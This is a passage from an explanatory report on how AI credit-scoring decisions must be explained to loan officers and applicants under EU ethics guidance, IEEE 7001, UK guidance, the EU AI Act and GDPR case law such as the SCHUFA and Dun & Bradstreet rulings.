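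The order matters most for the choice of model. By the testing phase, the bank has paid for a working system and will be reluctant to replace it, even if applicants cannot follow its decisions. If the team considers explainability while drawing up requirements, it can still choose a simpler model at little cost.

Dainow and Brey use a loan system to show how strict the requirement can be. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision in a human-readable format, because its decisions affect individual people. The need for transparency is lower for a system that manages appointments, which might have only a limited effect on anyone's life. If a team cannot meet a requirement for technical reasons, they say, the importance of that requirement helps determine whether the project gets approval. An unexplainable loan system could therefore be rejected even though an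 unexplainable appointment system would be approved.

The comparison is sound as a rule about stakes, but the type of system is only a rough guide to how high the stakes are. An appointment system at a hair salon can do little harm, but an appointment system that ranks hospital patients by urgency could delay a cancer diagnosis. "Human-readable" is also a low standard, because in software it usually means only that a person can read the text. A labeled list of model weights would meet that standard without helping the applicant understand the decision.

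### Explaining to users and being able to explain

Dainow and Brey discuss explanation under both transparency and accountability. Transparency includes explaining decisions to users. Under accountability, the developers or operators who answer for a system must be able to explain how and why it has certain characteristics or produces certain outcomes. In the loan case, the letter to the applicant falls under transparency, while the developer's ability to tell an auditor why the model gives so much weight to the account balance falls under accountability.

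Dainow and Brey include a third duty under human agency: end users and others affected by a system "MUST receive comprehensible information about the logic involved", along with its significance and likely consequences for them. This is firmer than anything they write about explaining decisions under transparency, where the research proposal "should" describe how users will get explanations, and only "whenever relevant". The duty under human agency has no such qualifier, perhaps because its wording resembles that of the EU's data protection law. It also clearly covers the applicant, who is one of the "others affected".

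The duties depend on each other. Dainow and Brey argue that without transparency people cannot understand a system's outputs, let alone contest them, so errors would go uncorrected. They also say the system should record its own decisions so that people can review them later, for instance in an audit after an end user has questioned its behaviour. The applicant's question then starts a review, and the developer's records make it possible to answer her. She has little reason to ask if she never receives an explanation, and the bank has nothing reliable to tell her if the developer cannot explain the model.

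Under this division, no task requires developers to compare the explanation given to users with what they know about the model. Developers must consider whether the system could give people false or misleading information, and a careful team would include its explanations in that check. But a bank could keep an accurate technical file for auditors, send applicants letters that misstate the reasons for refusals, and believe it had met both requirements.

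The guidance's account of accountability is also limited. Dainow and Brey take accountability to mean that the people who develop or operate a system take responsibility for how it works and for its consequences. The guidance contains only parts of the relation between actor and forum that Bovens describes. Independent third parties should be able to audit the system, and developers should consider how end users and others can complain and receive a response, but nobody has the power to compel an answer. Guidance for research projects cannot create that power, so it has to come from law or from whoever pays for the system.

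The loan officer's role is also unclear. Dainow and Brey first write that "developers or operators" must be able to explain the system, but their conclusion three sentences later mentions only developers. "Operators" could mean the bank, the officer or both. Dainow and Brey do ask for training for users and for a description of how humans will understand the system's decisions and override them. An officer would need both to do more than pass on a score.

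### How binding the duties are

The document opens with a disclaimer that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and Dainow and Brey tell applicants for Horizon Europe funding that the approach is not mandatory. Version 1.0 also contains what look like two reviewer comments in the text on privacy, one of which begins "Can we think of adding requirements". The expert group likewise does not guarantee that a system that passes its assessment list is trustworthy, and the group's opinions are not the Commission's official position.

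Still, researchers who want EU funding cannot ignore the subject. EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for applicants, states that all AI-based systems must be ethical and that this requires an ethically focused approach to their design, development, deployment or use. Applicants may choose another method, but they have to show reviewers that they are taking such an approach, and the 63 tasks are a convenient way to do so. A commercial bank that develops a loan system with its own money does not face this review. The EU AI Act has since created binding duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

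The qualifications in the guidance weaken it more than the disclaimer does. Proposals should describe how decisions will be explainable "whenever relevant", and the explanation should include reasons "where possible". Developers apply most of the tasks "to a degree matching the type of research being proposed". By contrast, Dainow and Brey allow no exceptions to the rule that end users must know when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule is easier to meet than the duty to explain decisions, since it requires only one sentence on a screen.

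Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because the same document has to serve both a mathematician studying learning algorithms, who has no users, and a company about to test a product on patients. Dainow and Brey also limit the discretion they give. They write that explainability is particularly relevant for systems that can cause significant harm or affect individual rights, so a team building a loan system could not credibly call it irrelevant. If nobody can trace the decisions a system will make, the team should open it to scrutiny as far as possible or formally justify why it cannot, and wanting to protect intellectual property is not a sufficient justification.

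They also set a minimum requirement that, even where the reasons for a decision cannot be explained, the system or the organisation deploying it should always have some way to explain what the decision was and what data or features it used. How much this helps the applicant whose file was missing a digit depends on how the bank interprets the requirement. If the bank lists only the kinds of data it used, she learns that her balance played a part, but if it lists the figures, she can see that the balance is wrong. Listing the figures requires almost no extra work from the bank, and a developer who takes the purpose of the requirement seriously would choose to do so.

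### Sorting explanations by reader and by content

Dainow and Brey let each project decide what to give a particular reader. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe is more specific. The IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes technical standards, wanted levels of transparency that an assessor could measure and test. It published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022).

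The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. The honesty requirement excludes false or deceptive information, so the bank's misleading letters would not comply. The standard uses "explainability" only for the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts, which is close to understandability.

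According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the final standard sets five levels of transparency for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the wider public, certifiers, accident and malfunction investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the draft levels that applies to robots. For end users, level 1 is a manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 "what would you do if…?" The drafters left level 5 undefined. For accident investigators the levels rise from a simple recording device to tools for visualising a log that includes the reasons for the robot's main decisions.

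A refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down and what would happen if her balance were higher, and the upper levels for end users cover both. But she fits poorly into the five groups. The drafters meant the standard to cover loan recommendation systems, but the loan officer is the one who uses them, and the applicant is more than a bystander. If she counts as a member of the public, she would learn from the draft's lower levels that she is dealing with an automated system and what data it records, but not why she was refused.

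Compliance is also easy, because the draft only requires a system to reach level 1 for a single group. A manual for loan officers could be enough. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want developers to publish the level for every group. An ethical risk assessment should determine which levels a system needs, and developers should justify leaving out the higher ones. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the fictional manufacturer omits the "why" function because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. A bank would have trouble justifying the omission on similar grounds.

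British guidance starts from the person who receives a decision. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is joint advice from the UK's data protection regulator and its national institute for data science and AI. It is for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about individuals. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* emphasises that people want different details depending on the decision, the setting and their own situation. The Alan Turing Institute lists six types of explanation, which would give the refused applicant different things:

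| Type | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the refusal, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which information about her the bank used, and how |
| Fairness | What the bank did to avoid bias, and whether it treated her like comparable applicants |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
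| Impact | How the bank considered the effects of its decisions on her and on others |

The guidance also distinguishes explanations of the process, which describe how an organisation designed and runs its system, from explanations of the outcome in one case. The applicant may need both, since she cannot tell from an explanation of her own refusal whether the bank discriminates by age. The Turing Institute adds that when a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, the organisation should explain how that person used the system's output to reach their judgement. A loan officer who overrode a favourable score would have to explain why.

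Unlike Dainow and Brey's division, the responsibility type includes in the explanation who must answer for the decision, so the applicant knows where to take her complaint. Following the advice is optional, as with the European documents. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so the ICO may change it.

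International organisations have taken up the same idea in more general terms. According to Winfield and colleagues, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats transparency as a way for people to understand and challenge the outcomes of AI decisions. Dainow and Brey based their six principles partly on a framework of values proposed by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

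### Testing an explanation

Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which describe what a system does, such as calculating a credit score, from non-functional requirements, which describe how well it has to do it. Explainability is a non-functional requirement, like speed, security and reliability. Such qualities are hard to test until someone makes them specific, for example by replacing "the system is fast" with "the system answers 95 percent of requests within two seconds."

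A non-functional requirement often creates functional ones. To make the bank's refusals explainable, developers may have to build a log of inputs, a tool that finds the most influential inputs, and a program that writes the letter. Dainow and Brey expect this because transparency and oversight usually require features that the system would not otherwise need. They want teams to treat ethical requirements like any others, so if the system fails a test of one, the team should take the failure as seriously as a bug and keep working until the system passes.

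Under the guidance, developers should test whether end users understand the system's behaviour, and should not assume that others will read its output as they do. But the guidance doesn't specify a test method, a number of participants or a passing score. The checklist at the end of the document includes a yes-or-no question on whether end users and other stakeholders understand the system's purpose, capabilities and limits. A team answers it while specifying objectives, before the system exists, so it can only promise that people will understand the system.

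Users' understanding is hard to measure, so the IEEE standard has assessors check for features instead, such as a manual or a "why" function. Two assessors are likely to agree on whether a feature is present, and developers know exactly what to build. But a robot with a "why" function reaches level 3 even if users misunderstand its answers.

A bank could test understanding directly by recruiting people without technical training who resemble its applicants and giving each a letter that explains a refusal based on a fictional file. It would ask them which figure counted most against the applicant, what she should do if that figure is wrong, and whether a somewhat higher balance would have changed the decision. A second group would answer the same questions after reading a letter that says only that the credit score was insufficient. If both groups do equally well, the explanation has not improved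 understanding. The requirement might then be that at least 80 percent of readers answer all three questions correctly, and that no large group, such as older applicants or people reading in a second language, falls far below that figure.

This would measure whether people understand the letter, but the letter could still be false. Testers also have to change the inputs it mentions, run the model again and confirm that the result changes as the letter implies. Both tests are needed because a clear but false letter misleads people, and an accurate letter that they can't understand is useful mainly to the developer.

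The 80 percent figure is arbitrary, as any other would be. The right threshold depends on what happens to people who misunderstand, which is why the expert group tied the need for explanation to the severity of the consequences. Winfield and colleagues add that it is hard to decide what to require, or how to measure compliance, without knowing what the transparency is for. If the letter is meant to help applicants contest refusals, the bank should count how many readers notice an error that testers planted in the file. If it is meant to help them qualify next time, the bank should ask readers what they would change before applying again. Winfield and colleagues also warn that explanations can make people trust a system too much, so a good test would include some wrong decisions and record how many readers accept them.

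## What must professional users be able to understand under the EU AI Act?

Guidance on ethics by design leaves each team to judge how much a loan officer or an applicant needs to understand. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act sets part of this by law. The high-risk systems listed on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include credit scoring that can deny people a loan.

If a software company built the bank's scoring system, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The company must design the system and write its instructions so that the bank can interpret the scores, and the bank must have a competent person oversee the system. That person, here the loan officer, has no duties of their own under the Act. If the officer misreads a score, the legal question is whether the company's instructions and the bank's training were good enough. Most of these duties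 do not apply until December 2027.

### What the provider has to tell the bank

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency must also allow providers and deployers to meet their other duties for high-risk systems. Günther and colleagues stress that the article is about the deployer's understanding of what the system can do and where its performance is limited.

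The system must come with instructions for use, and the information in them must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Recital 72, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, adds that providers should take into account what deployers are likely to know. But a deployer is usually an organisation. A bank, for example, employs both data scientists and loan officers, so a provider could argue that a manual only the data scientists can follow is comprehensible to the bank.

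The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people's rights at risk. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups, such as older applicants, and what input data it needs. They must describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to store and interpret the system's logs.

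Two items directly concern explanation. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output. For example, the company might write that the system can list the inputs that lowered a score the most. Article 13(3)(b)(vii) covers the information deployers need to interpret the output. The company might write that a score of 0.8 means about eight in ten similar borrowers repaid, and that scores close to the threshold are unreliable. Both items apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose system cannot produce explanations may have nothing to report under the first.

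A bank also becomes a provider itself if it adapts a general-purpose AI system to assess loans, and it must then write instructions and documentation for a model that another company built. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original company to give the bank documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to avoid it.

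### What the loan officer must be able to do

Article 14 is about individuals. The provider has to supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
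- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The 2021 draft required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, but the final text replaced "fully" with "properly". The change is sensible, because nobody fully understands a large neural network, and an overseer such as a loan officer doesn't need to.

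*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021), a study of the draft Act, points out that interpreting a system's output correctly puts the overseer in a position to decide whether to reject it. In the case of the applicant whose file shows $4,000 instead of $14,000, an officer who knows only that the system is right nine times out of ten has no reason to suspect this refusal in particular. If the officer can see the balance on the screen next to the applicant's bank statement, they can find the error in seconds.

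The provider only has to enable officers to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual might be enough, although an officer can know about the bias and still accept every score. A provider that takes the risk seriously could design the system so that officers enter their own assessment before they see the score.

Article 26 requires the bank to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as much as training, because officers whose managers reprimand them for overruling the score cannot oversee the system, however well they understand it. The bank must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Sovrano and colleagues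 infer from the draft of the suspension rule that users must understand the system's workings in real time and anticipate its output. Their reading seems too demanding, because a bank could suspend a system after a sudden jump in refusals without being able to predict any single score.

If the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement doesn't fit the missing digit well, because the applicant's balance is relevant even though the figure is wrong. Inaccurate data like this is more a matter for data protection law.

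Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. A bank that offers its loan officers a suitable course has probably complied, even if some of them learn little from it. Article 26's stricter requirement of "necessary competence" remains, but until it applies, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's main rule on what loan officers should know.

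### A readable model, an explanation method or a good manual?

Article 13 sets no method for making a system transparent enough, and readers of the law disagree about what it demands.

Some have argued that providers will have to replace opaque models with interpretable ones, and the Act's text gives this view some support. Article 13 concerns how providers design and develop a system, which a manual does not change. Recital 72 also envisages deployers who understand how the system works. The European Commission justifies the law partly by noting that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged.

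Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) reject this reading in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*. They argue that the Act neither bans black-box models nor requires explanation techniques, which have technical limitations of their own. Instead, it relies on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight. Some of them worked at the Commission, which drafted the law, so their paper is good evidence of what the drafters intended, though it doesn't bind a court. They wrote before the EU adopted the final text, which added the two items on explaining and interpreting outputs to the instructions for use. Those items don't undermine their conclusion, because they are required only "where applicable", a phrase that would make little sense if every high-risk system had to be explainable.

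Sovrano and colleagues find more substantial obligations in the draft. They distinguish "user-empowering" explainability, which helps people use a system correctly, from "compliance-oriented" explainability, which helps providers and authorities check whether the system complies with the law. But they define explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, which a good manual also has to some degree. This narrows their disagreement with Panigutti and colleagues, which is mostly about whether an assessor should measure a system's explainability and be able to find it too low.

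Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an "explanation card" to each explanation, stating in plain words which conclusions the reader can draw from it and within what limits. They think such cards could help providers comply with Article 13, but do not claim that the article requires them. Their work also suggests that adding a popular explanation tool does not necessarily enable anyone to interpret the output, since a standard dependence plot can mislead its readers. They have not yet tested with users whether the cards reduce such misreadings.

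Article 13 is probably best read as requiring a result and leaving the means to the provider. What that result requires depends on the meaning of "interpret". For Broniatowski, interpreting a score means relating it to the decision at hand. A manual can provide much of what this takes by stating what 0.8 means and how often such scores are wrong, but it cannot explain why a particular applicant scored 0.4. The loan officer seems to need some information about the individual case, because Article 14 refers to overriding the output in "any particular situation". The bank also needs this information to meet its separate duty under Article 86 to explain the decision to the applicant.

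An interpretable model would make this information easy to produce, but the company could also show the officer the inputs and let the officer change them and rerun the model. No court has settled the question, and the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

### Different documents for different forums

The Act requires information for deployers, authorities and the public, and a single document would not serve all three.

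| | Technical documentation | Instructions for use | Public notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 11 and Annex IV | Article 13 | Article 50 |
| Author | Provider | Provider | Provider or deployer |
| Reader | Authorities and the bodies that certify systems | Deployer | People who encounter an AI system or its output |
| Main content | Logic, design choices, data, test results | Purpose, limits, interpretation, oversight | The fact that AI is involved |
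| Use | Judge whether the system complies | Use the system properly and override it | Decide how far to trust what they see or hear |

The technical documentation is the most detailed. Under Annex IV, it covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and their assumptions, what the system optimises for, the training data and the test reports. A supervisor investigating whether the loan model penalises older applicants would start with this documentation.

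This file must also include the instructions for use and the provider's assessment of what people need in order to interpret the outputs. An authority can then compare what the provider told the bank with what the provider knew. Dainow and Brey's guidance has no such check, so a provider that keeps an accurate file but sends its customers a misleading manual runs a greater risk under the Act than under the guidance.

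Some readers of the technical file are not engineers. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI systems on the market. They can ask for it "in accessible language". The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, can also order companies to explain their systems. It can fine a company that supplies misleading information and impose daily penalties on one that ignores a formal request. These bodies are forums in Bovens's full sense because they can question the actor and expose it to consequences.

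The bank can also use the instructions for use to demand a correction if the company promised a certain accuracy for young applicants and the bank's own records show much worse results. Providers of credit-scoring systems also have to put their instructions in a public EU database, where a journalist or an applicant could read them. An applicant who did so would learn how the system is supposed to work, but would learn nothing about her own refusal.

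Article 50 covers situations in which people might not realise that AI is involved. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deep fakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* summarises. A bank chatbot that takes loan applications must come with a notice that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious to the applicant. A scoring model that only the loan officer sees does not fall under Article 50, but the applicant will learn about it through Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

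### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most high-risk duties were to apply two years later. The amendment postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy, with its weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
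| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 and Annex IV for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

The Commission can also limit how far Articles 13 and 14 apply to a product if existing safety law for that product protects people at least as well as those articles do. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

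An exemption for older systems matters more to the loan applicant than the new date. If the bank puts its scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that if a single unit is on the market before the deadline, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore refuse someone a loan in 2030 using a system whose provider never had to write instructions under Article 13. It is unclear whether retraining the model on newer loans would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private banks have none.

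### Standards, guidelines and the dispute over the delay

The official reasons for the postponement are that companies lacked the technical standards they needed and that member states were late in setting up their authorities. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into steps that an engineer can follow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they comply with the requirements it covers. The standard on transparency could therefore determine in practice what a loan officer gets to see.

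In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations responsible for the standards, took exceptional measures because they had fallen far behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented the first finished standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists 14 October as the date it takes legal effect. The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises its own work, so it does little to clarify what a deployer must be able to understand.

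The standards closer to that question are at an earlier stage of development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body, shows that a draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. A companion draft on transparency will contain requirements and guidance for providers in every sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

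Drafters of a transparency standard must decide what to measure. Sovrano and colleagues argue that a metric of explainability should work for every type of model, adapt to readers with different needs, and show whether explanations help people assess risks to fundamental rights. It should also be accessible and give reproducible results, and they worry that subjective evaluations would not be reproducible. That shouldn't rule out tests with users, because another team can repeat a test made up of factual questions and compare the results. A greater danger is that a clear but false explanation could score well on their kind of metric, because they treat truth as separate from explainability. Article 13 requires information to be correct, so a standard would also have to test for correctness.

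The European Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, cover only Article 50. In May the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Guidelines on Articles 13, 14 and 26 would be more useful to the bank and its supplier. The amended Act requires the Commission to write them, and a work plan reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* schedules them for 2026.

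Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendment more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to buy time. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups want EU leaders to back full enforcement. Raposo is right that the main demands on high-risk systems survive, at least those on explanation, because the amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. Providers can fairly complain about having to meet requirements that nobody had translated into technical terms. But they could have written an honest manual without a standard, and the delay mainly harms loan officers and applicants.

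The drafting of the standards has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her request matters to people outside the industry because they will be affected by the level of explanation that the standards set.

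## What explanation does European law give a person affected by an automated decision?

The provider's instructions and the loan officer's training help the bank interpret a score, but they don't give the applicant a right to an explanation. That right comes from other rules. The oldest are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 86 of the AI Act and a new directive on consumer credit have added more. These rights overlap, and lawyers disagree about which one a refused borrower can use. From here on, we assume the applicant's bank operates in the EU.

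### What the GDPR promises

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data, to disclose automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also describe the significance and expected consequences of the processing for that person. If the controller is a bank, Article 13 applies when it collects data from the applicant herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Under Article 15, she can ask for the same information later, together with a copy of her data. Article 12 requires the bank to give this information concisely, intelligibly and in plain language.

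These duties apply at least to the decisions that fall under Article 22. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

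That list does not include an explanation. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears as a safeguard only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals create no obligations by themselves, so scholars argued for years about whether the right existed.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman started the debate over this question with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017). They wrote that the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them, and that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction.

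In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that people had only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, not a right to have a particular decision explained. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain, so they can only require a general description. Wachter and colleagues read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to put the right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final law left it in a non-binding recital. On this reading, a bank could comply by telling every applicant that it scores people on age, income and account balance.

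Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the information must be meaningful to its recipient, who is rarely an expert, and must help her exercise her other rights. They also doubted that explaining a system can be neatly separated from explaining a decision, because someone who fully understands a model and knows what went into it can work out the result. Malgieri and Comandé (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They used "legibility" to mean that people should be able to understand for themselves the data and the methods that organisations apply to it.

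Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR. Their case on Article 15 was weaker, because people can use that article after a refusal, when there is already a decision to explain.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to, had to decide who owes an explanation before it could say what one must contain. The first question arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients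 made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the term broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score's effect on the loan applicant was significant because, according to the German court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

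The judges also considered that she could be left without any explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe her information about the logic, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might owe it but generally could not provide it, because it receives only the score.

The ruling also means that scoring of this kind is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies, even if nobody invokes the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

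The ruling's reach is uncertain. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the score. An agency whose clients treat its score as one factor among many could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the broader view that a suggestion from any AI system could count as a decision if it plays a significant role in what a human then decides (reported by DataGuidance).

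This matters to the applicant because a loan officer is involved as well as the model. If the officer only passes on the score, the decision is still solely automated, since the EU's data protection authorities disregard human involvement that has no real influence on the result. If the officer considers her file but follows a low score almost every time, the applicant can argue that the score was the decision. Her argument would be weaker than the one against SCHUFA, because the gap that worried the judges arises only when a separate company calculates the score. Her bank runs the model itself and has the information she wants.

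### What counts as an explanation

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, citing trade secrecy, and lost. The federal administrative court found that it had not explained how it arrived at her score. It had told her only that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data.

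The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her was also hard to reconcile with the refusal. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

She then had to get the ruling enforced. The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
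- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

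The CJEU started from the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and compared its translations. The information has to be useful in Dutch and Portuguese, relevant in Romanian, and important in Spanish and Polish. The German and English words can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It did the same with "logic", which is "procedure" in the Czech version and "principles" in the Polish.

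A person affected by an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. The judges called this a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in that person's case. They took the word "explanation" from Recital 71 but based the right on Article 15. They said the main purpose of Article 15 here is to let people express their view and contest the decision. People cannot do either properly if they do not understand the reasons for it.

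The court sided with Selbst and Powles on this point, and its requirement that the information be intelligible is close to Malgieri and Comandé's concept of legibility. The ruling contradicts Wachter and colleagues' claim that Article 15 covers only a general description, but it upholds their point that the right depends on a solely automated decision.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The controller can't leave out the explanation because the model is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the data were used. The English text of the corresponding paragraph in the judgment doesn't include these words, but a bank that only listed age, income and balance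 would hardly have explained its procedure and principles.

The judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the bank could write that the model would have approved the applicant with a balance of $14,000, which is the statement Günther and colleagues use in their example. The judges did not address the risk that such advice would no longer hold after another small change.

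The court's words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation of a score does not satisfy Article 15 if the company calculated the score another way. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described, it had to explain the difference. A bank that sends applicants inaccurate explanations therefore breaks the law, although someone still has to discover the inaccuracy.

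### When the bank claims a trade secret

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

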